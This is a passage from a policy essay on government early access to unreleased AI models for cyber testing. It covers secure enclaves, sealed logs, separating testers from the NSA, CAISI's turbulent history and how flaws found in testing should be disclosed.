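Running the model on isolated government computers gives the most secrecy. The developer installs it in a classified facility, and the developer's staff can't read the government's requests. The government has to pay for specialised chips, cleared engineers and protection of the model's weights. It also keeps the only logs, so anyone checking whether it has followed the rules has to rely on its own records. No public account of the logs in the August framework specifies who would keep them or whether they would include the contents of requests.

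#### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The processor encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key. It also issues a signed fingerprint of the software inside, which changes if anyone changes the software. After both check the fingerprint, the developer sends in the model's weights and the tester sends in the questions. The program runs only when both have approved its code, and the results go to the recipients they agreed on. When the enclave shuts down, the processor destroys the key, so nothing left in memory is readable.

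*TRUCE* (2024) set out ways for a trusted third party or protected hardware to host both a model and a private test. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an early trial in which UK AISI and Anthropic worked with OpenMined, a developer of privacy software. They used GPT-2 and a public set of biology questions, so neither side risked revealing anything confidential. Anthropic could read the code that fed in the questions, but not the questions themselves. The test took under two hours.

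Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or OpenMined, went further in November 2026 by testing a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One test used questions on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks that no model had processed before. Another, with Singapore's AI safety institute, used the institute's private prompts for harmful content. Encryption of this kind adds less than 5% to the computing work, and the main delays came from legal work and code review.

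The guarantee depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not conspiring. In this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that checked the fingerprint, so a government that distrusted Google would have gained little. Some of Google's code was also closed to inspection, which the outside evaluator accepted. Flash Lite ran on a single graphics processor, whereas the largest models need many linked machines. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service and notes that enclaves for ordinary AI services are becoming practical. Running a full-size frontier model in an enclave is still harder.

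An enclave can limit misuse even though the developer never sees the questions. If the approved program returns only a score, an official who loads a foreign ministry's software in place of a test gets a number instead of an exploit. Returning only a score works well for questions about nuclear or biological knowledge but badly for hacking tests. UK AISI's staff read transcripts of those tests to catch cheating, and a program that releases the transcripts also releases any exploits in them.

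#### Logs in other hands

For hacking tests, a better option is to split the logs. The developer sees when each person used the model and how many tokens they used, but not what they wrote. An independent body with security clearance holds the full contents under seal and opens them for a later audit or if the developer notices suspicious use, such as heavy use by someone who finished testing a week earlier.

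The agency must not be able to alter the sealed record. The developer's server can keep a fingerprint of each request, which shows whether anyone has changed the text. The server's count of requests shows whether any are missing from the record. If the model runs in a government facility, the third party has to control the logging equipment there, or the agency could switch it off.

This arrangement is slow and expensive. The third party needs cleared staff who understand hacking, and its archive of secret tests and working exploits is a target for theft. It is still the best available choice for classified cyber work, because the developer learns no secrets and nobody has to trust the agency to report on itself. Unclassified tests, which probably make up most of the work, can stay on the developer's servers with ordinary logs.

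### A sample 30-day specification

The terms below are for a cyber evaluation of one unreleased model. All the numbers are hypothetical. The third party is an independent, security-cleared body that hosts the simulated networks and keeps the logs.

| Term | Hypothetical value | Effect on operational use |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Measure hacking ability and safeguards, only on listed systems | Merely forbids it |
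| Version | One late version on days 1–27, the release version on days 28–30 | Small |
| Safeguards | Normal version throughout; cyber refusals off on days 4–24 only | Makes it difficult on other days |
| Location | Model on the developer's servers, simulated networks with the third party | Makes it difficult |
| Depth | Answers, written reasoning and token probabilities; no fine-tuning | Makes it difficult to adapt the model |
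| Connections | No internet; a local store of common tools | Makes it difficult |
| Test material | Files registered before day 1; third party approves additions; typed messages of up to 500 words | Makes it difficult |
| Users | 12 named testers with hardware keys | Forbids sharing and makes breaches traceable |
| Queries | 300 runs of up to 2,000 requests each, 600,000 in all | Makes it difficult on a large scale |
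| Computing | 100 million tokens a run, 30 billion in all, at most 3 billion a day | Makes it difficult on a large scale |
| Classified questions | 200, in an enclave that returns only scores | Makes it difficult |
| Logs | Times, users and token counts to the developer; contents to the third party | Makes detection likelier |
| Duration | Every account expires at 6 p.m. on day 30 | Makes it difficult afterwards |
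| Deletion | Exploits by day 37, transcripts by day 120, sealed logs after two years | Merely forbids keeping copies |

The 300 runs would let the testers try three simulated networks 100 times each, with a standard error of no more than 5 percentage points on each. That is generous for testing, but it doesn't rule out espionage. A run on Zero Energy typically cost $168, so 300 runs would cost about $50,000. Anthropic's OpenBSD search cost under $20,000, so the same money would pay for more than two such searches. The prices come from different models and tasks, but they are comparable enough to show that a volume limit alone can't prevent espionage.

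The limits on connections and test material are more effective. An official who wanted to search a foreign government's software would have to get it past the third party or type it in 500 words at a time. The connection limit works only if someone other than the agency runs the simulated network. The model runs on the developer's servers and only sends back commands, so if the agency's own computers carry them out, the agency can direct them at any target.

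Under these restrictions, testers can't try a new idea at the weekend unless someone is available to approve the new files, and they learn less about how the model behaves on the open internet. The local store of tools reduces that loss, and it would have removed UK AISI's stated reason for giving its agents open internet access in July. The third party should have to answer within a day, because the testers have only 20 or so working days and could lose several of them to slow approvals.

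If officials insisted on a copy of the weights, the terms in the table could stay much the same, but most of those that make operational use difficult would then only forbid it. Even if the model stayed on the developer's servers, none of these terms would stop a tester from telling a colleague in intelligence what the model can do.

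## Keeping testers separate from intelligence and military users

A tester with access to an unreleased model can give an intelligence officer a login, the exploits that the tests produced, or a description of what the model does well. A firewall is the set of rules and barriers meant to keep these from intelligence and military users. Blocking the login is fairly easy, but the description is hard to block because a tester can pass it on in one conversation.

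Intelligence and military agencies are less likely to gain a head start by giving information to testers than by receiving it from them. An agency can make tests more realistic by telling testers how foreign hackers work, without getting access to the model. But an agency that supplies a test and sees the score does learn something about the model, so an agreement should name the people who receive results.

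### Forms of separation

A civilian testing body with its own director and budget is the most visible form of separation. An intelligence agency can't order the body's staff to search for a zero-day, and a developer can sign an agreement with the testers alone. But a small body has to borrow experts from other agencies, and they may take what they learn back with them. The American design includes this kind of borrowing, as CAISI's TRAINS taskforce brings in specialists from other agencies, including the NSA.

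Testers can also be separate from operators within one agency, if nobody holds both jobs and operational managers have no say over testers' careers. This stops the person who finds a flaw from also using it against a foreign network. It works less well when people change jobs, as they often do in a field with so few specialists. A cooling-off period between jobs helps, but how long it should last depends on what the person knows. Models improve so quickly that a description of an old one soon loses its value, but an unpatched flaw may stay useful for years. A tester who has seen such a flaw should therefore stay out of offensive work until the software's maker has fixed it.

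Separate computers and accounts keep operators from running the model or copying exploits from the test files, and anyone who tries can be identified from the logs. These measures can't stop testers from telling operators what they know, and an administrator who manages both networks can access both.

The testers' reporting line determines who sees their findings first and who can tell them what to look for. If the head of testing answers to a commerce or science minister, an intelligence chief has to ask for results, and the request leaves a record. This protection is weakest against a president or prime minister, who can give orders to both the testers and the intelligence agencies.

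A time delay bars operational units from the model until a set date, such as its public release. Outsiders can check the date more easily than they can check who spoke to whom. But a unit that knows about the model in advance can prepare during the delay, and testers may still find flaws that these units exploit after it ends.

All these barriers apply only to the testers, so an agency can avoid them by going directly to the developer. The NSA seems to have obtained Mythos Preview this way. An agreement meant to prevent a head start therefore has to cover the developer's other dealings with the same government.

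### The NSA's double role

The American program puts an intelligence agency in charge of an important part of testing. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director sets the cyber threshold and decides which models meet it. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA share work on the benchmark, but the director makes the final decision. *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), a US senator's appeal to two White House officials, instead describes the threshold as a joint task of all three. It also notes that the director decides when it is appropriate to share assessments with developers and researchers.

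The NSA's director also runs American electronic espionage and has traditionally commanded US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. This creates a conflict of interest even if everyone involved is honest. A low threshold would give the government up to 30 days of access to more models. An agency that wanted to keep using a flaw would also have a reason to tell developers less about what its tests had found. There is no public evidence that the NSA has set a low threshold or withheld findings, but the threshold is classified, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

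Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an industry audience in August 2026, "We want access to all the models". DiMolfetta points out that "access" might mean using a company's service, running a copy on government computers or testing classified networks. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had supplied an unreleased model. He said people would always check that the agency's use of AI complied with the law. But surveillance law, which protects people from unlawful spying, does not assure a developer that a model submitted for testing will be used only for testing.

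The agency's defensive side is also involved in its wider use of AI. In September its cybersecurity chief said AI would help analysts do work that takes days or weeks "much faster", according to *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A rule that lets only "cybersecurity" staff receive a model would therefore need to specify what they may do with it.

The August framework may contain a firewall, but the government has resisted attempts to find out. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts this secrecy with drug approval and vehicle safety,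 where courts, journalists and independent experts can later review decisions using published criteria and records.

### CAISI since June 2026

The division of work between Commerce and the NSA followed a dispute within the administration. In May, Commerce officials were resisting a White House proposal to put an AI evaluation centre inside the intelligence community, according to a Washington Post report cited in Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). The order signed on 2 June left CAISI in Commerce but made the NSA responsible for the threshold.

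A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's account, links the instruction to fears that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

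The halt was partial. NIST's page for the renamed body, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June. The restriction may therefore apply mainly to American models, or officials may allow exceptions for reports on Chinese ones.

Publishing test results protects against a head start because intelligence officers learn them along with everybody else. A report that circulates only inside government gives its readers private knowledge of what a model can do. Testers have good reasons to withhold working exploits and detailed attack methods, but a summary of how often a model succeeded is much less dangerous, and UK AISI regularly publishes such figures. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible while continuing to work alongside the NSA, which seems sensible.

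CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. The White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving the director of NIST to oversee the centre, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026).

By October the administration had renamed CAISI, replacing "AI" with Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". It also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, to report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The official reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. In November, two former officials said CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according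 to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others hope being closer to the president will bring the centre more influence and money.

The move would weaken CAISI's separate reporting line, though it would not put CAISI under the NSA. In October Trump also made Jay Clayton the coordinator of federal AI policy. Clayton is the director of national intelligence and oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Senior officials who coordinate testing would then work closely with those who oversee spying, even though the testers would still formally belong to Commerce.

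CAISI still makes agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, but it has much less influence over the decisions that follow. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's new model days before the June export controls, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision to impose them. CAISI also had only a peripheral role when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. That delay came from the government, not the developer, although nobody has publicly tied it to a test result.

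### The case for using the NSA

The NSA's job includes breaking codes and hacking into networks. It has secure buildings for classified tests and sees what foreign attackers do. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes a unit that brings "a hacker mindset to defense" and uses the agency's knowledge of threats to protect AI systems. The unit is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which already works with industry, so it would be a good place for testers who have no operational duties.

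In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) overstates the NSA's role by calling it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models by attacking them. CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and the Energy Department supplied the expertise for Anthropic's nuclear classifier. The claim is more plausible for classified hacking tests and code-breaking.

Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools. He also wanted a role for the Commerce Department. His argument supports letting the NSA use such models, which it could do under a separate contract, but it doesn't show that the NSA should decide which models the government examines.

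A dispute over encryption shows both the value of the NSA's involvement and the difficulty of judging it. Starting in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to VandeHei, the administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all three paused it.

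In December the NSA publicly urged organisations to move faster to encryption that can resist quantum computers. OpenAI and Anthropic said the weaknesses they had found did not affect these newer standards and posed no immediate threat. The agency denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

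A pause could protect banks and their customers while they upgrade, but it could also protect the NSA's lead in breaking codes. The public warning is good evidence of a defensive motive, because every organisation that upgrades becomes harder for the NSA to read. Yet the agency knew about the companies' progress months before the banks did. It could have used that time to decide which foreign messages to collect before their senders changed encryption, though nobody outside government can tell whether it did.

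VandeHei also reports that the NSA sometimes delays the release of models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several that he does not name. If this is right, developers have a much stronger reason to cooperate with the NSA than the word "voluntary" suggests, and a firewall matters more.

### Outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and judges whether a model meets it, and that nobody outside the agency has the access and expertise to catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres, which work for the government under long-term contracts, as independent assessors. The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a centre run by the nonprofit MITRE, and the Institute for Defense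 Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing.

Federally funded research and development centers could test the models. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when approving cloud services. Using the centers would take extra time and money, but less than setting up a new testing body.

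This would be a useful check on errors, and on assessors who might want to please a developer. It would be less effective at keeping testers separate from intelligence and military users, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint the assessors and already pays them. The Institute for Defense Analyses' centre is an especially awkward choice because its main sponsor is the NSA. An assessor could correct the agency's threshold and still pass on everything it learned about a model.

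NIST could sponsor the assessments instead. It already has a federally funded cybersecurity research centre, which MITRE runs. The contract should also forbid assessors from sharing model access or unpublished findings with any agency's operational units.

### The British arrangement

UK AISI belongs to a civilian science department and has far more money than CAISI. ABC News reports that CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer puts CAISI's funding at $15 million, including part of a government loan, and says UK AISI has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI's budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, so it has less need to borrow testers from an intelligence agency.

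UK AISI's extra resources seem to produce results. Transformer found that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities, but do not credit CAISI with finding any. The comparison is rough, because CAISI may have reported flaws that developers did not publish.

The institute is formally separate from the intelligence services, but people and knowledge move between them. It works with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ as the institute's interim director. Such links make sense because the cyber centre needs to warn hospitals and companies about new threats, and someone who has worked at GCHQ will understand hackers better than most civil servants. But once the cyber centre has a finding, only GCHQ's own rules prevent the agency's spies from seeing it.

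In *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (Axios, 2026), the NSA's British counterparts said they got Mythos through UK AISI. No comparable public report describes CAISI passing a model to the NSA. If the British account is right, Britain has the stronger civilian tester but also the clearer case of testers' access reaching intelligence staff. Anthropic may have agreed to this. An access agreement could permit it by naming GCHQ's cyber centre as a recipient for defensive work and barring the centre from giving access to the rest of GCHQ.

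### Dual_EC_DRBG and NIST's independence

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has already learned how an intelligence agency can exploit a civilian body's trust. Encryption depends on random numbers that an eavesdropper can't predict. In 2006 NIST published a standard for generating them that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method from the NSA. The method used two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a whole number is easy, but working out that number from the result is practically impossible.

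The generator holds a secret number, *s*. It calculates *sQ*, removes 16 bits from the point's horizontal coordinate and outputs the rest. The horizontal coordinate of *sP* becomes the next secret. Suppose whoever chose the points *P* and *Q* made *P* equal to *dQ* and kept the number *d*. That person can take one block of output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, one of which gives *sQ*. Multiplying *sQ* by *d* gives *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, which reveals the next secret and every number the generator will produce after it. The person can find the right guess by checking the candidates against a little more output.

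Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described this possible back door in 2007, but NIST kept the generator in its standard. In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed the NSA had deliberately weakened a standard. NIST then advised people to stop using the generator, and later removed it from the standard. The NSA has never publicly confirmed that it had *d*.

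NIST was a separate civilian institution with its own staff and reporting line, but this did not protect it. One of its scientists asked in 2004 where *Q* came from, yet NIST still published the method with the NSA's points. In 2014, a panel of outside experts reviewed NIST's work and advised it to hire more cryptographers and make sure it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. The panel also urged NIST to seek changes to the legal requirement to consult the NSA where that requirement hindered its independence.

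This case qualifies the idea that testers can safely take advice from intelligence agencies. An intelligence agency could steer AI tests away from an ability it wanted to keep secret, or recommend safeguards it knew how to defeat. CAISI can safely use the NSA's advice only if it has enough experts of its own to check that advice and enough independence to publish its disagreements.

### Splitting and merging the NSA

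After the Snowden leaks, President Obama appointed a review group that included a former counterterrorism chief and a former deputy director of the CIA. In December 2013 it recommended making the NSA's defensive branch, the Information Assurance Directorate, a separate agency within the Defense Department. It also recommended that different people lead the NSA and Cyber Command. The group accepted that attackers and defenders learn from each other, but thought they could keep doing so from separate agencies.

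Obama kept the joint leadership and did not split off the defensive branch. In 2016 the NSA instead merged its defensive and spying directorates into a single operations directorate. Its director, Admiral Michael Rogers, argued that the two sides needed to work together more closely. Critics warned that companies would be less willing to report weaknesses to an organisation that might exploit them.

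The NSA partly reversed the 2016 merger in 2019 by creating a Cybersecurity Directorate, which gave companies a recognisable defensive organisation to deal with. The directorate still answers to the same director as the agency's intelligence staff, and one of its purposes was to make better use of foreign intelligence. The public record doesn't show whether the merger led the agency to exploit flaws it would otherwise have reported. But the merger is evidence that a reorganisation can remove an internal barrier without any change in the law.

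An access agreement should therefore bind the NSA by name, whatever its internal structure, and end automatically if the agency merges the testing unit with an operational one. CAISI should hold the model accounts and be able to reject the NSA's tests, while NSA specialists help design the classified ones. CAISI or an outside assessor should have to agree to any decision that a model is covered. There should also be a quick way to resolve disputes, so that neither side can use up the 30 days by stalling.

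CAISI is too small to do all of this now. Until it can hire more people, NSA staff will have to run some of the classified tests, and the agreement should bar those staff from offensive work until the flaws they have seen are patched.

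## Deciding what happens to the flaws and results that testing turns up

Barring testers from offensive work until a flaw is fixed does little good if nobody tells the people who could fix it. An access agreement has to specify who is told what about a test's results, and how soon.

Testing can reveal weaknesses in the model, flaws in other organisations' software, and what the model can do. Weaknesses in the model, such as jailbreaks, should go to the developer the same day, because only the developer can fix them. If a technique would probably work on competitors' models, testers should warn those companies too. Intelligence agency staff could also use a jailbreak to get round the safeguards on an ordinary commercial account, so operational units should not see the details before the developer has fixed the problem.

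When the model finds a flaw in somebody else's software, the report should go to the software's maker as soon as testers confirm the flaw. The maker usually isn't a party to the access agreement and may not know about the test. Security researchers commonly give makers 90 days before publishing details, and a similar deadline would suit a government tester.

Nobody can patch a model's hacking ability. The developer needs to know about it before launch, in time to strengthen the safeguards, and defenders such as CISA need enough warning to prepare. By release day, the public should get a summary that includes success rates but no working exploits. CAISI's reports, now halted, would have been the obvious place to publish that summary.

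Flaws in other people's software cause the most trouble, because an offensive unit gains from them only while the maker doesn't know.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

Since 2010 the US government has had a procedure for deciding whether to report a zero-day or keep it for hacking. The procedure was secret until 2014, when Bloomberg reported that the NSA had exploited Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this and revealed the procedure to support its denial. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* says that agencies had largely ignored the procedure until 2013. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, recalled that only the NSA was reviewing its zero-days, and that it did so internally.

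The current rules are in the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). The default is to disclose vulnerabilities unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest in the use of the vulnerability" for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

An Equities Review Board makes the decisions. Its members come from the CIA, ODNI, the White House budget office and seven departments: Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury. The NSA and Cyber Command take part through the Defense Department. An official of the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, runs the process, and the NSA provides its secretariat. Software makers and the public have no seat. The procedure has five steps:

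1. An agency that learns of a new flaw, not yet publicly known, sends the secretariat a description and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Those agencies have five business days to object or to explain how the decision would affect their own work.
4. If they can't agree, the board votes.
5. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that submitted the flaw has seven business days to tell the maker. If the board chooses secrecy, it reconsiders every year, or within one business day of learning that somebody else is exploiting the flaw.

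The board weighs four kinds of interest. The defensive questions include how widely people use the product, how likely an enemy is to find the flaw, how much damage the flaw could do, and whether users would install a patch. The board balances these against the flaw's value for intelligence, policing or military operations, and whether the agency could get the same result another way. It also considers the effect on relations with industry and other countries if they learned that the government knew about the flaw.

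The charter doesn't specify how to weigh these interests, and the facts are often uncertain. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk from a flaw in its code, because other companies build that code into medical devices, bank machines and other products.

The board can also choose something between disclosure and secrecy. It can limit how agencies use a flaw, warn only selected organisations, or tell the maker indirectly.

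Agencies don't have to submit a flaw to the board if they bought it under a nondisclosure agreement or if a foreign government shared it under a memorandum of understanding. They report these exemptions to the chair, and other members learn only how many there were.

Almost none of this is law. Congress requires annual reports, but a president can change the rest after notifying the intelligence committees. Jason Healey, a former CISA strategist, told Zero Day he could easily imagine the Trump administration making secrecy the default.

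### What the published figures show

The government has long claimed to disclose more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. The only detailed public figures are in ODNI's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, including 29 new submissions and ten that the board had kept secret in earlier years. ODNI could not report how many the makers had patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

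If the board disclosed 90% of new submissions that year, its 29 disclosures would mean it kept about three, but ODNI did not publish the number kept. The 90% claim also leaves out flaws that were exempt from review, so an agency could buy a hundred zero-days under nondisclosure agreements without changing the percentage.

An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the appendix, complained that the public can't tell how often offensive agencies outvote defensive ones. The case for publishing that figure is strong because it would reveal little about any particular flaw.

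### Whether flaws found with an unreleased model must go to the board

The charter's wording probably requires flaws found in model testing to go through the process, because it applies whenever the government learns of a new flaw, whatever tool found it. CAISI can bring such flaws to the board through the Commerce Department. But the White House did not mention the process in Executive Order 14409, and no public document applies it to model testing.

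The exemption for nondisclosure agreements could become a loophole. The order makes the government's access to covered models subject to "nondisclosure requirements", so an agency might argue that its agreement with the developer exempts any flaw the model finds. That argument would be weak, because such an agreement exists to protect the developer's secrets, not to conceal bugs in another company's product. The agreement could close the loophole with one sentence stating that it does not prevent either side from telling a software maker about a flaw.

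The bigger problem is the number of flaws. Six weeks after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic reported that researchers and partners had found more than 23,000 flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects (Cimpanu, 2026, *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*). Officials from ten agencies probably couldn't debate flaws at anything like that rate. They would have to decide in batches or leave the sorting to the NSA's secretariat, and either would weaken the interagency review that justifies having a board.

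The timetable could also leave an agency as the only party that knows about a flaw for most of its time with the model. The periods for notification, comment and disclosure add up to 13 business days, not counting time for disputes, and a 30-day access period contains only 20 to 22 business days.

The government should report flaws found under evaluation access directly to the maker, without going through the board, and no agency should be able to request a delay for operational reasons. An exception would be reasonable for software with no significant civilian use, such as the controls of a hostile state's missiles, if the civilian head of testing had to approve each case in writing. The government would lose some intelligence under this rule, but it could still look for flaws with a model it had bought for operations and submit those to the board.

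### How long a secret lasts

The case for secrecy is that an agency may be able to use a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about, to discover a planned attack. If rivals are unlikely to find the flaw, the agency loses a source of intelligence by reporting it, and the public gains little extra protection. The argument therefore depends heavily on how often other people rediscover flaws.

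If others find flaws at a constant rate *r* per year, the share still unknown to them after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). Two 2017 studies give a historical range for *r*.

The research institute RAND examined a private collection of zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the flaws in a year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* puts the risk of rediscovery in the first 90 days at under 1%, and the average exploit's life at 6.9 years. If exploits stopped working only because outsiders found the flaws at RAND's rate, they would last about 17 years on average, but they also stop working when a maker happens to rewrite the faulty code.

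A Harvard team studied flaws in browsers, Android and an encryption library, and found more overlap. The first version of the team's paper put rediscovery within the same year at 15% to 20%, according to the security news site Naked Security. The revised version, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), lowered the overall figure to 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android.

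Neither study measured quite what the board needs to know. Lawfare points out that RAND counted how often flaws became public, whereas the worry is that a hostile agency finds one and keeps it secret. RAND's collection was also small and perhaps unusual. *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, a Motherboard article, reports that in the experience of the head of Exodus Intelligence, which sells zero-days, they lasted about a year on average and three at most. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017) also warns that the same data give very different percentages over a month and over a decade.

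Both studies also predate models that can search a whole operating system for under $20,000. The last row of this table therefore uses a hypothetical rediscovery rate of 2 per year for a time when many actors have such a model, which means somebody else finds the same flaw after six months on average.

| Assumed rate | Still secret after 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
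| RAND, 5.7% a year (*r* ≈ 0.059) | 99.5% | 97% | 94% | 75% |
| Harvard, 12.7%, treated as yearly (*r* ≈ 0.136) | 99% | 93% | 87% | 51% |
| Hypothetical, many actors have the model (*r* = 2) | 85% | 37% | 14% | under 0.01% |

If an agency finds a flaw on its first day with an unreleased model and the public gets the model 30 days later, the flaw will almost certainly still be secret on release day, because the old rate roughly applies until then. Under the hypothetical rate, its chance of staying secret for another year is then 14%, instead of 94% under the old rate. Over the first five years, the agency can expect about six months of secrecy instead of more than four years. If trusted partners get the model before the public does, the decline starts when they receive it.

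This strengthens the public-interest case for disclosure. A flaw that will probably be known within a year yields little intelligence, and whoever finds it next may use it against American hospitals. But the likelihood of exposure also gives the agency a reason to hurry. It may have to move an operation from next spring to this month, while the flaw still works, and officials could approve a break-in they would have rejected with more time to think. An access agreement should therefore forbid any use of a flaw while a decision about it is pending.

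The formula doesn't account for some flaws being easier to find than others. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first disclosure, so the risk of rediscovery is far from constant. Obvious flaws are found quickly, while obscure ones can last for decades, as the OpenBSD bug did. But if one copy of a model finds a flaw easily, another copy will probably find it too, so even a rate of 2 may be too low for flaws found in testing.

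### When makers can't keep up

Disclosing a flaw protects people only if somebody writes a patch and users install it. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* described a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that the company had reported to maintainers. About 4% of the total were therefore marked as fixed. The true share may be somewhat higher if maintainers fixed flaws without anyone updating the ledger, but most of the flaws clearly remained unfixed.

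Many maintainers of open-source software are volunteers. If they can't act on a report, sending it to them lets more people know about the flaw and gives attackers another inbox where they could find it. At the hypothetical rate, someone else would find 7% of flaws before they were fixed if repairs took two weeks, and 39% if repairs took 90 days.

The government should not use a flaw even if nobody is going to fix it this year, because the agency using it would benefit from the delay and have a reason not to help the maintainer. Testers should send the most dangerous flaws first, with a suggested patch, and hold back minor ones for a few weeks if a project asks. The agreement should reserve the held reports for repairs and keep operational units from seeing them.

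The US government has tried to organise such a queue. Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them, and prioritise repairs. The White House (2026) launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July and said it was already collecting information on flaws. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026), the Treasury manages the program, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute helped build its reporting platform, and officials planned to use models including Mythos to look for flaws.

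Coordination should help prevent duplicated work, such as five banks scanning the same library and sending its maintainer five reports of one bug. But SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to fix anything. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had oversold the program but expected it to help organisations decide what to patch first. There is no public count of the repairs it has produced.

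K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse is separate from the arrangement for early access to models. Testers could still send their findings there, since it is a natural place for them, but someone should first decide who can read the submissions. The NSA advised on the clearinghouse's design, and the Defense Department takes part. At launch, the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) found that the rules for sharing information were also unclear.

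A database of confirmed, unpatched flaws in American infrastructure would be very useful to a hacker who stole it. It would also help an agency that hacks foreign networks, because those networks run much of the same software. There is no public evidence that the NSA has used Gold Eagle's reports in this way, but no published rule forbids it, and companies will consider that when deciding whether to report a flaw. The Treasury could fix this by promising not to share submissions with operational units and by logging everyone who opens one.

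### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. Few makers can write and distribute a patch that quickly, so the state often learns of a flaw before it is fixed. The rules also restrict researchers from publishing details before a patch exists, and from sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

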